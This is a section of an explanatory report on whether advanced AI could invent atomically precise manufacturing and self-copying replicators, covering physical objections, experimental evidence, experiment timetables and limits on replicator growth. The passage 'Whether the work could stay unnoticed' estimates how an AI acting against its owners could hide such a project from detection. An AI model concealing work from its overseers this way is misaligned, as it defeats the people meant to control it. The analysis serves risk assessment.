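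All three studies with success rates are preprints from one company that wants to sell the technology. The co-authors include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two longtime allies of Drexler. Blue and colleagues say that their data are not public, and the teams identify their products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations. The evidence is good enough to take seriously, but it would be much stronger if an independent laboratory repeated the results.

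### Jones's objections

Jones accepted much of the physics in *Nanosystems* but doubted that anyone could turn it into working machinery. In 2005 he listed his objections in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. One objection is that every atom vibrates at room temperature, so small parts constantly flex and change size.

The size of this motion is easy to estimate. If s is the stiffness of an arm (the sideways force on its tip divided by the distance the tip moves), the tip typically strays in any one direction by

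x = √(kT/s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. An error of 0.1 nanometres might be enough to hit the wrong atom.

| Stiffness | Typical error at room temperature | Chance of an error above 0.1 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 newton per metre | 0.06 nanometres | 12% |
| 10 newtons per metre | 0.02 nanometres | 1 in a million |
| 25 newtons per metre | 0.013 nanometres | 1 in 10^14 |

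Small changes in stiffness therefore have a large effect on the error rate. Jones agreed that a stiff enough arm could position its tip to within an atom's width, but pointed out that simulations usually fix the machine to an immovable base. If an arm with a stiffness of 25 stands on an equally flexible base, the combined stiffness is 12.5, and the chance of error rises from 1 in 10^14 to 1 in 25 million. At a million operations per second, the arm would make a mistake every 25 seconds.

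A reply to Jones in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* notes that microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. This shows that heat doesn't make such precision impossible. But these microscopes are large instruments on heavy bases, so it remains an open question whether a machine made entirely of tiny parts could be as precise.

Jones also doubted that the parts would keep their shape. The proposed gears and bearings have strained bonds and a lot of exposed surface, where atoms often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond particles, for example, develop a coating like graphite. The reply offers adamantane as a counterexample. It is a piece of diamond with ten carbon atoms and hydrogen on its surface, and it melts at 270°C without turning into graphite. So hydrogen can protect a small, compact piece of diamond, though a strained gear may behave differently.

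The Ottawa experiments provide some evidence for Jones here. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms next to the gaps moved and formed new bonds by themselves. The carbon patterns of Cowie and colleagues lasted for days to weeks, but at 4 kelvin (−269°C), where almost anything lasts. A structure typically survives for about

t = 10^−13 seconds × e^(E/kT)

where E is the energy it needs to rearrange. Surviving for 12 days at 4 kelvin takes a barrier of only 0.015 electronvolts, while doing so at room temperature takes 1.1. (The bonds in the tool molecules take about 5 electronvolts to break.) The carbon patterns may well be that stable, but someone would have to warm them up to find out. Blue and colleagues also removed silicon at 77 kelvin, which is still −196°C.

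Jones reported that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where they could be compared directly with simulations of sliding diamond surfaces. Molecular machines would have huge internal surfaces, so even slight friction could heat them enough to damage their parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and Merkle, replies that designers have known about friction and sticking since 1959 and have modelled their bearings mathematically and on computers. This shows that designers haven't overlooked the problem, but Jones distrusts their models. A better reply is that friction limits a machine's speed more than it limits what the machine can do. If drag is proportional to speed, a machine running at a tenth of the speed produces a hundredth of the heat per second. Friction could therefore make Drexler's throughput figures unattainable while slower versions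 of his machines still worked.

Two more objections concern parts that have been designed only in outline. *Nanosystems* includes an ingenious electric motor, but nobody had worked out which atoms go where, and it needs extremely precise gaps between its surfaces. The factory also needs a pump that admits raw materials and keeps out water and oxygen, which would ruin its tools. Pumps in cell membranes are selective, but they sometimes let the wrong molecules through. If one molecule in a million is the wrong kind, an arm that handles a million per second would get a wrong one every second. Two such pumps in a row would reduce this to one every 12 days, if the second works as well as the first.

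Jones's remaining objection was that nobody had described a believable route from existing laboratories to such machines. He still thought that scaling mechanical engineering down to atoms would be "very much more difficult" than many of Drexler's followers believed when he was interviewed several years later, as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which wants to build diamond machinery, keeps a list of unsolved technical problems that includes the ones Jones raised, and calls the list "almost certainly incomplete".

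### The 2006 verdict

The US Congress asked for an official judgement on self-assembly, in which molecules in a liquid come together through random motion. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that this works for materials and simple devices, but that errors limit how complex the product can be. Each added part brings another chance of a mistake, and simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes. Complex products therefore need additional measures, such as removing faulty parts between stages.

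The committee found no fundamental barrier to patterning matter at the scale of atoms, and said that Drexler's arguments for his factories used accepted science. But it had very few experiments to go on. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the factories could perform, how often they would fail, how fast they would run or how efficiently they would use energy. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

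People read more into this verdict than it contains. Sceptics sometimes treat it as a finding that the machines are impossible, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* puts the encouraging part in its title. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

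Twenty years later, experiments have begun to answer two of the committee's questions. A few mechanical reactions work, with error rates ranging from almost half, for leaving carbon on bare silicon, to none detected in 163 trials of the redesigned tool. Speed and energy efficiency, which would determine how quickly such machines could produce computers, are still almost entirely theoretical.

### What living cells prove

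Nature is full of molecular machines, which gives Drexler's supporters one undisputed piece of evidence. At a 2005 debate in Nottingham, which the physicist Philip Moriarty helped write up, one speaker pointed to ATP synthase, a rotating protein that makes the cell's main fuel, and to a virus that injects its DNA into bacteria. The speaker called them a "tremendous existence proof" of radical nanotechnology, then asked whether they also prove that Drexler's version is feasible.

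Living cells show that heat and random motion don't prevent molecular machinery from being fast, accurate and able to reproduce. A bacterium such as *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes in a rich broth, and in roughly an hour on little more than sugar and salts. Each of its ribosomes adds only about 20 amino acids a second to a protein, so a molecular factory can produce its own mass quickly even if each machine is far slower than Drexler's. Cells also copy DNA with only about one mistake in a billion letters, because some of their enzymes check and repair the work of others.

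But every known example works in water or in membranes surrounded by it, and makes a limited set of materials, such as protein, wood, shell and bone. No cell makes silicon chips, copper wire or diamond gears. Cells also work on different principles from Drexler's machines. Jones's *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology* defines soft matter as material in which the forces between parts are about as strong as the effects of heat. Biological machines are soft in this sense, and many need random motion to work. A stiff machine in a vacuum would have to suppress that motion. The speed at which bacteria multiply therefore does not prove that machines made of the materials in *Nanosystems* could copy themselves as fast. Forecasts that assume it does typically take their doubling time from cells and their computers from Drexler.

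Engineers can already build some soft machinery. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a planned shape by pinning parts of it together. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger, Friedrich Simmel and colleagues made a 25-nanometre DNA arm that electric fields could swing between positions within milliseconds. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) summarises a review that describes moving DNA structures, their possible uses in sensors and drug delivery, and unsolved problems with stability and large-scale production.

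Proteins are harder to design, but they can do more chemistry. In 2022 Alexis Courbet, David Baker and colleagues designed protein axles and rotors that assembled themselves, though they turned at random because they had no motor. AI programs have since made protein design much easier. In 2025 Anna Lauko, Baker and colleagues used AI to help design new enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond. None of these systems can copy itself, and all of them rely on cells or laboratory machines to make their strands or proteins.

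Smalley's claim that such machinery must stay in water may be too strict. The National Research Council noted that engineers can modify biological molecules to work outside the cell, and that chemists had made short, rigid chains from artificial building blocks. Soft machines might also help build computers without making all the materials, for example by arranging wires or other electronic parts.

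The water-based machinery in cells can even make an efficient computer, the human brain. The brain uses about 20 watts, so if it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, compared with about 10^12 useful FLOP per joule in the imagined developer's data centre. But nobody knows how to grow brain tissue that runs a chosen program, so this doesn't show that water-based machinery can make computers the developer could use.

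### A scale of possible outcomes

Whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible depends on the kind of machine, because a slow one that makes three materials could exist even if Drexler's factory could not.

| Outcome | What it could make | Evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered biology | Copies of itself, biological materials, chemicals | Exists |
| Soft machinery | Designed structures in water, perhaps arrangements of electronic parts | Working parts, but no complete system |
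| Limited stiff machinery | A few hard materials, perhaps slowly or in deep cold | A few reactions from one company |
| Full diamond-like machinery | Most stable solids, including computers and more factories, at Drexler's speeds | Calculations and simulations |

Soft machinery seems very likely to be possible, since it needs better versions of parts that already exist. Limited stiff machinery seems more likely than not, because the Ottawa experiments show that mechanical positioning can select a reaction, and slower or colder operation weakens the objections about friction and heat. Full diamond-like machinery requires favourable answers on surfaces, friction, motors, seals and error rates. If each of the five had an independent 70% chance of going well, the chance of all five going well would be 17%. The 70% is only an illustration, and the problems are not really independent, but people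 who find each reply to Jones convincing can easily overlook how much less likely it is that all the replies are right.

| The developer's molecular machinery | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced kind that proves possible | Limited stiff machinery | Engineered biology to full diamond-like machinery |

The central value is a judgement about whether physics and chemistry allow atomically precise manufacturing, however long it takes to develop. Even if the technology is possible, it gives the developer no extra computers until someone builds the first machine, and today's tools for placing atoms are far from able to make one.

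## Judging how an AI could build the first such machines

The developer's AI workers would start with computers, money and existing laboratories. Those laboratories can make proteins and DNA to order, and a few can move single atoms, but none can make a replicator, a machine that copies itself. The AI workers would have to use the existing tools to build better ones, and repeat this until they could build a replicator. How long this takes depends mainly on how often they have to wait for an experiment.

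### Yudkowsky's route

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described one way an AI could build the first such machines. The AI designs protein molecules by computation and has existing laboratories make them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions from outside. With that machine the AI builds a more capable one, and after a few generations it has stiff machinery that copies itself. He imagined this might take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in that week.

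He gave the same route in *AGI Ruin* (2022), as a lower bound on what a sufficiently capable AI could do. Neither version explains how soft proteins would make something stiff. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, gives the fullest argument for that step. It argues that proteins already help to build bone and wood, which are much harder than most proteins, so specially designed ones might build tiny arms that place atoms. Evolution would not have found such an arm, it argues, because the arm is useless until it is complete. One design, which exists only on paper, needs just 2,596 atoms, about a quarter as many as hemoglobin.

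Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and don't expect the testing to take very long. Most of the disagreement about the route is over whether they are right about the testing time. Dividing each generation of tools into four stages makes this easier to judge.

| Stage | What more thought can replace | What needs physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Searching through candidates, where models are accurate | Measuring materials and reactions that nobody has studied |
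| Fabrication | Planning the work and choosing parts that are easier to make | Making the parts |
| Testing | Choosing informative tests and getting more out of each result | Taking the measurements |
| Repair | Listing the possible causes of a failure and ranking them | Finding out which cause is the real one, and whether the correction works |

### Why computers can't simply calculate the answer

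Design would need no experiments if a computer could work out exactly what any group of atoms will do. Physicists know the equations, but solving them exactly takes too much computation. Electrons repel one another, so a computer can't treat them one at a time. It has to assign a number to every way the electrons can be arranged among the molecule's orbitals, the states an electron can occupy. With n electrons and n orbitals, the number of arrangements is roughly

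4^n × 2/(πn)

so each extra electron makes the calculation almost four times as large. For 40 electrons there are about 2 × 10^22 arrangements. The developer's data centre, at 10^21 operations per second, could perform one operation on each in about 20 seconds if it had somewhere to store them. Adamantane, the ten-carbon piece of diamond, has 76 electrons. One operation on each of its arrangements would take 100,000 times the age of the universe.

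Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the average density of electrons at each point in space, and the compute it needs grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate standard method needs compute that grows with the seventh power. Doubling the size of a molecule makes the first calculation 8 times as long and the second 128 times. A thousandfold increase in compute would let the AI study molecules ten times as large with density functional theory, but only 2.7 times as large with the more accurate method.

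Compute probably isn't the deciding factor in whether an AI could invent nanotechnology, although a reader's comment under *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a 2023 critique of Yudkowsky's route, argues that the AI may first need far more compute, which only nanotechnology could supply. One gigawatt of compute may already be plenty if good approximations will do, but even a million times more wouldn't be enough if the work needs exact simulation of large molecules.

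Energy barriers calculated with these approximations are often wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted speed of a reaction about 50-fold, which can reverse a prediction about which of two reactions will be faster. In one example from the critique, a simulated germanium-tipped tool failed four times out of five to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, but in a later and more advanced simulation it succeeded every time. The Ottawa team tested a different germanium tool on silicon, so its trials don't show which simulation was right about diamond, but the difference in results between bare and prepared sites shows how much a detail of the surface can matter.

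Long periods are also difficult to simulate. Simulations of moving atoms usually advance by about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) per step, so following a machine for one microsecond takes a billion steps. At one step per second, that would take about 32 years.

### What learned models changed

People once objected that predicting how a protein folds might take planet-sized computers, even for a superintelligence. *AGI Ruin* notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins to within about the width of an atom. Yudkowsky was right about this. AlphaFold made its predictions by learning patterns from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades, without solving the equations of physics.

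The same method is harder to apply to stiff molecular machines, because nobody has a collection of measured examples to learn from. The Ottawa experiments supply only a few hundred trials of a handful of reactions. Developers can instead train a model on approximate simulations. Such a model runs much faster than the simulations but also learns their errors. A common mistake is to treat success with proteins as evidence that an AI could design any molecular machine without experiments. A forecast probably makes this mistake if it cites AlphaFold without identifying a source of data on other materials.

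Protein design, which means finding a molecule that performs a desired function, has improved even faster than prediction. The clearest figures are for proteins designed to stick to a chosen target.

| Work | Designs that stuck to their target | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Longxing Cao, David Baker and colleagues (2022) | Usually well under 1% | 15,000 to 100,000 designs per target |
| Joseph Watson, Baker and colleagues (2023) | 19% | 95 designs per target |
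| Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues (2025) | 46% on average, 10 to 100% by target | Far fewer designs per target than in 2022 |

A protein that binds to a target is among the easier kinds to design. An enzyme is harder, because its atoms have to be in the right places at every step of a reaction, and a machine with moving parts is harder still.

Even a success rate of 46% would not let an AI build a complicated machine at the first attempt. If a machine has ten new parts and each works with a probability of 46%, all ten work about once in 2,400 attempts. Testing the parts separately takes far fewer trials. With nine candidates for each part, or 90 in all, there is a 96% chance that every part has at least one working version. This assumes that failures are independent and that parts which work alone also work together, which is often false. Still, better models can replace thousands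 of trials with dozens, though they haven't yet removed the need for a round of testing.

### titotal's critique

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) makes the most detailed case against a fast route. The writer, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed attempts to build diamond machinery. The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to finish the first three of its four steps by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Almost all its members worked on theory. The only experimental team, Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced a few blurred images.

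The obstacle was repairing the microscope's sharp tip, which often loses its atomic structure during an experiment. On silicon, the experimenters could repair it in place, but on diamond they repeatedly had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The theorists had not considered this problem, and no simulation of the reaction itself would have revealed it.

titotal also doubted that soft biological machines would help to build stiff ones. Two reactive tools may stick to each other whatever is holding them, and a computer-controlled microscope seems a better holder than a wobbly protein. It's a good objection, because a long protein arm could easily be flexible enough to hit the wrong atom fairly often. Enzymes avoid the problem by surrounding the molecules they work on, so a protein-based tool would probably have to do something similar.

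titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they ever came. Part of this critique is now out of date. titotal wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, but the Ottawa team has since done it many times, though on silicon. The 60-year estimate is also weak evidence about what an AI could do, because it extrapolates from a field with one small experimental team. But more optimistic forecasts have done worse. titotal quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

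Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied in the comments that the rate of human research was irrelevant, and that the question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He guessed about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only 5% that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal thought it over 95% likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but put the chance of diamond-like factories that build everything, including themselves, at no more than 10%. So they disagreed less about physics than about how long the experiments would take. Yudkowsky commented that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" machines, because the word "diamondoid" drew attention to one unsolved kind of chemistry.

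Dropping diamond makes the route more plausible because a designer can choose from an enormous number of other materials, but it also gives up some of diamond's advantages. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that without very stiff parts, each operation succeeds only some of the time, so the machinery needs a system for repair and recycling, as a cell does.

Repair matters especially for a machine that copies itself. If making a copy takes a million operations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, about 37% of the copies will work. If each machine makes two copies before it wears out, it leaves 0.74 working successors on average, and the population dies out. An AI could raise that average above 1 by correcting errors, making the design tolerate them, or making each machine last longer. It would need to see real failures to know which of these to do.

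### Ten thousand immortal experts

A commenter under *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* imagined 10,000 of the smartest engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. The team would have 10^30 FLOP for simulations but effectively no informative experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing nanotechnology that works the first time, and added that a superintelligence would be more capable than this team.

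Another participant, who runs a company trying to build molecular machines, answered that the team would certainly fail, just as no amount of thinking can tell you how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The comparison is a little unfair, because chemists have published a great deal of relevant data and nobody has any about the fingers. But thinking alone still can't establish facts that the existing data leave open.

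The simulation budget is also too small to model adamantane exactly. The developer's data centre would take 32 years to carry out 10^30 FLOP. That is enough for an exact calculation to perform one operation on each arrangement of about 53 electrons, fewer than adamantane has. The team would therefore have to rely on approximations that it couldn't check.

The AI could look for designs that work even if its approximations are somewhat wrong. The commenter who proposed the experiment thought that the same team, given only the knowledge of 1900, could probably have reinvented nearly everything built since by adding generous safety margins. This is plausible for aeroplanes, since engineers in 1900 could look up the strength of steel and wood, but less plausible for machines that depend on reactions nobody has measured. Unlike aeroplanes, diamond-like replicators are also not known to be possible.

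The 40% is an intuition, as the commenter said, and the amount of thought is generous, since the developer's 20 million AI workers would need 500,000 years to match it. But these workers could run experiments, so the key question for them is how many experiments they would need.

### A timetable

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become, but not about how hard it is to develop particular technologies. It suggests defining the technology concretely and stating assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control. For a first replicator, the total time is roughly

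T = N × (d + (1 − d)/P) × (e + w/s)

N is the number of rounds of experiments, and d is the fraction that must run one after another because each depends on the last. P is the number of other rounds that can run at once. In each round, making and measuring things takes time e. Thinking takes a person time w and an AI time w/s, where s is the AI's speed advantage.

| Rounds | One week each, in sequence | One month each, in sequence | One month each, with a tenth in sequence and the rest ten at a time |
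|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 weeks | 10 months | 2 months |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 8.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 83 years | 16 years |

Parallel work saves a lot of time, but rounds that depend on one another must still run in sequence. In the last row, the 100 such rounds would take 100 months, or 8.3 years, even with an unlimited number of laboratories.

Faster thinking helps less. Suppose each experimental round takes a month, with 10 days of thought and 20 days of laboratory work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would cut the 10 days to 86 seconds. A hundred rounds in sequence would then take 5.5 years instead of 8.3. Thinking another hundred times faster would save less than two and a half hours in total. A forecast that describes the AI's thinking in thousands of subjective years but gives no number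 of experimental rounds usually leaves out this limit, as Yudkowsky's one-week forecast does.

Better thinking could also change the other quantities in the formula. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same online supplement, lists several ways. An AI could find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick and unreliable tests at once. It could combine several tests and separate the results afterwards, or build equipment that tests faster. These gains multiply, so if the AI halves both the laboratory time per round and the number of rounds, 5.5 years falls to about 1.4.

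Nobody knows what N is. A single protein part may need only one or two rounds. If the route takes ten generations of tools and each takes ten rounds in sequence, the total is 100. That seems a reasonable central guess, though a machine that needs new chemistry for every part could take 1,000. *AGI Ruin* says that training an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, so the AI would have to succeed largely with what it had learned elsewhere.

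### Automated laboratories

An AI could shorten each round by replacing the people in the laboratory with machines. titotal argued that the work would go at human speed as long as the AI relied on human staff, and that to replace them, people would first need to build a specialised automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people acting only as an AI's hands would work faster than people do now, and that a million superintelligences with willing human helpers might finish such a laboratory in a year or two.

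Results from recent automated laboratories support parts of both positions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the AI chose about 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein and cut the production cost by 40%. That is about 6,000 tests per round, so automation already makes large-scale parallel testing possible. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

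At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab, robots made fabrication fast, but testing was the weak stage. The lab's team reported in 2023 that the robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the measurements and argued that the lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its automatic analysis had misidentified the products.

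Both laboratories repeat standard operations on samples large enough to handle. Placing atoms requires extremely clean surfaces, a high vacuum and often very low temperatures, and existing robots do little of that work. Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could prepare microscope tips and position atoms, which would remove some of the delays his team faced. For now, automation is likely to speed up the protein steps of Yudkowsky's route much more than the later ones.

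A commenter on *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* asked why anyone would start with tiny self-copying machines when larger ones should be easier to build. Larger ones probably are easier. Robot factories that build robot factories would be one example, and they could also build laboratories. An AI might therefore reach molecular machines sooner by automating ordinary industry first, although that would itself take years.

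### Whether the work could stay unnoticed

The developer in the running example could work openly, but an AI acting against its owners' wishes would have to hide. According to titotal, people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such an AI if they looked. Kokotajlo agreed that secrecy would make the work significantly harder, and said he had not assumed secrecy.

A project also becomes harder to hide as the number of rounds grows. If each round had, for illustration, a 1% chance of attracting attention, the chance of staying unnoticed would be 90% after 10 rounds, 37% after 100 and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. The early steps might carry less risk than that, because a few orders for proteins look like ordinary research, but years of work with rare instruments would involve many suppliers and staff. Running ten experiments at once would save time but create ten times as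 much activity to explain. A hidden project is therefore plausible mainly if very few rounds are enough.

| The developer's first replicator, if one is possible | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of experiments that must run in sequence | 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Time per round with very fast thinking | 20 days | 7 to 30 days |
| Time until the first working replicator | 5.5 years | 10 weeks to 80 years |

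## Calculating how much matter and energy could become computers

The first working replicator would have almost no mass or computing power, so its value to the developer would depend on how fast it multiplies. Growing from a trillionth of a gram, about the mass of a bacterium, to a tonne is a 10^18-fold increase, which takes about 60 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Living example | Time for 60 doublings |
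|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Bacteria in a rich broth | 20 hours |
| 1 hour | | 2.5 days |
| 1 day | | 2 months |
| 3 days | Fruit flies, roughly | 6 months |
| 1 week | | 14 months |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 7 years |

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* uses bacteria, fruit flies and rats to guess how fast machines might eventually copy themselves. Bacteria may be too simple a model, because useful replicators must be able to make the machines that make everything else, including computers. Fruit flies have brains and can double their population in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that flexible computers might take longer to make. Rats are a more cautious comparison. They settle on days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time for machines.

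Larger machines copy themselves more slowly, partly because of geometry. A machine takes in material through its surface, which grows with the square of its radius, but its mass grows with the cube, so the time it needs to collect material for a copy grows in proportion to its radius. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimates that a machine taking carbon from the air would need about 3.4 hours to collect enough for a copy if its radius were one micrometre, and 20 minutes if its radius were 0.1 micrometres.

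Complexity slows copying too. A machine with more kinds of parts needs more kinds of tools, and it has to copy the tools as well. The simplest replicator that Freitas considers has two molecular arms, a basic computer and about 70 million atoms, and might copy itself in 100 seconds. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe the opposite extreme, a 500-ton space probe designed in 1980 that needs 500 years to copy itself, mostly to collect its fuel. They also point out that an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that takes decades to build a giant factory for making acorns.

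A replicator also has to make all of its parts. Suppose a machine makes 99% of its own mass but needs chips from an ordinary factory. Once the existing stock of chips runs out, the number of machines can grow only as fast as the factory supplies more. Forecasts that leave this out usually explain how a machine copies its frame and arms, but not where its computer comes from.

### What ends the doubling

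Another 60 doublings would turn the tonne into 10^21 kilograms, nearly the mass of the oceans, so something has to stop the growth long before then. Freitas studied how quickly escaped replicators could consume all living things, but most of the limits he calculated apply to any replicator.

Transport is the easiest limit to get around. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places. If the machines can't travel, those in the middle of a colony run out of room and only those at the edge can multiply. The colony's area then grows with the square of time, which is far slower than repeated doubling.

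Self-copying machines multiply more slowly if their design needs scarce elements. The molecular machine parts that Freitas examined are 4 to 8% sulfur, whereas living matter is only 0.2% sulfur. A machine made of such parts that used living matter as its raw material would have to process up to 41 times its own weight, and might take 41 times as long to copy itself. Designers could avoid most of this delay by choosing other elements, such as silicon, which makes up 28% of the Earth's crust.

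Energy is harder to replace. Natural radioactivity in rock provides roughly 10^−7 watts per cubic metre, while molecular machines, as designed, would need at least 10^5. Plants and other living matter store about 10^8 joules per square metre of land, ten times as much as sunlight delivers there in a day, but machines could burn this only once. For lasting growth they would need sunlight or nuclear power.

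A machine that runs on sunlight can't copy itself faster than it collects the energy to build the copy. That takes at least

t = mE/p

where m is its mass per square metre of collector, E is the energy needed to build a kilogram and p is the usable power per square metre. Freitas takes E to be 100 megajoules per kilogram, Drexler's estimate for carbon-rich materials. His figures for sunlight on land imply a p of about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. For machines twice as dense as water, the formula gives these times:

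| Thickness of the machine | Time to collect the energy for a copy |
|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 1.4 hours |
| 0.1 millimetres | 6 days |
| 5 millimetres, roughly the weight of today's solar panels | 10 months |

Solar-powered machines could therefore double every hour only if they formed an extremely thin film. Sheets a tenth of a millimetre thick, about the thickness of paper, could double in about a week if they used all their energy to copy themselves.

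Even thin machines stop doubling once they have covered the available ground, because each new one shades an old one. From then on, the total mass grows by the same amount every day. Freitas calculates that machines covering all the Earth's land could collect 6 × 10^15 watts and build 6 × 10^7 kilograms per second. At that rate, they would take 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things, however fast they had doubled at the start.

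### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Freitas balances the two:

P + S = 4πR²εσT⁴

P is the heat from the machines, S is the heat from sunlight (1.75 × 10^17 watts) and R is the Earth's radius. T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, σ is the radiation constant 5.67 × 10^−8 and ε, which Freitas sets at 0.97, measures how well the surface radiates. With no machines (P = 0), the formula gives 281 kelvin, or 8°C. This differs from the true average of about 15°C because the formula leaves out greenhouse gases and reflected sunlight.

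Each time a population of replicators doubles, it builds as much new mass as in all its earlier doublings combined, so the last doubling releases the most heat. Freitas calculates how long replicators feeding on plants and animals would have to take to complete the last doubling to keep the world below a given temperature.

| Average temperature | Shortest last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
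|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The last column uses Drexler's estimate for chemistry that wastes almost no energy, and Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. At the higher figure, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds have to slow down after converting only 0.001% of living matter if they are to keep the Earth below 27°C. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months.

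Machines that run on sunlight would add little extra heat, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Fusion plants, and satellites that beam power down, would add heat that the Earth doesn't receive now. At 10^15 watts, about 50 times the world's present energy use, the added heat would be 2 watts per square metre. Freitas's formula gives a warming of 0.4°C. The true figure would be higher because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3°C, so 2 watts per square metre would eventually warm it by about 1.6°C.

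Solar panels can also cause this problem. To supply 10^15 watts at 20% efficiency, they would have to receive 5 × 10^15 watts of sunlight. Bright desert reflects about a third of the light and dark panels about a tenth, so panels in the desert would add roughly as much new heat as the computers use. Panels floating on the ocean, which is already dark, would add very little.

### The least energy an operation can use

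The amount of computing a watt can power depends on how efficient the chips are. Better conventional chips might be about 200 times as efficient as today's, but the laws of physics set a much higher limit for ordinary computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961 from the fact that erasing information releases heat.

A stored bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it means forcing it into one chosen state, whichever it was in before, so the number of possible states falls from two to one. This lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. At temperature T this takes an amount of heat

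E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the minimum energy E needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many bit erasures each arithmetic operation requires. An operation on two eight-bit numbers outputs one, so it erases eight bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round the total to 10 erasures, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. This is 6.5 OOMs above the 10^13 they use as today's figure.

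Ten erasures per operation is optimistic for ordinary circuits. A circuit that multiplies two eight-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, and each gate normally overwrites its previous output with each new calculation. At one erasure per gate, the limit falls to about 10^18 FLOP per joule. A chip could get down to ten erasures only by reversing most of its intermediate steps instead of erasing their results.

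Colder computers could perform more operations per joule, since the minimum energy per operation is proportional to temperature. But the heat a surface radiates is proportional to T⁴, so at half the temperature, a computer could do twice as many operations per joule, but a cooling panel of the same size would radiate only one-sixteenth as much heat. On Earth, a computer colder than its surroundings also needs refrigeration, which uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

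### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, so a computer that lost none could in principle go below it. After an ordinary computer replaces 5 and 3 with their sum, nobody can tell from the 8 which numbers went in. A reversible computer would also keep the 5, so it could recover the 3 by subtraction. To keep these extra numbers from filling its memory, it could copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which clears them without losing information. This takes extra memory and at least twice as many steps.

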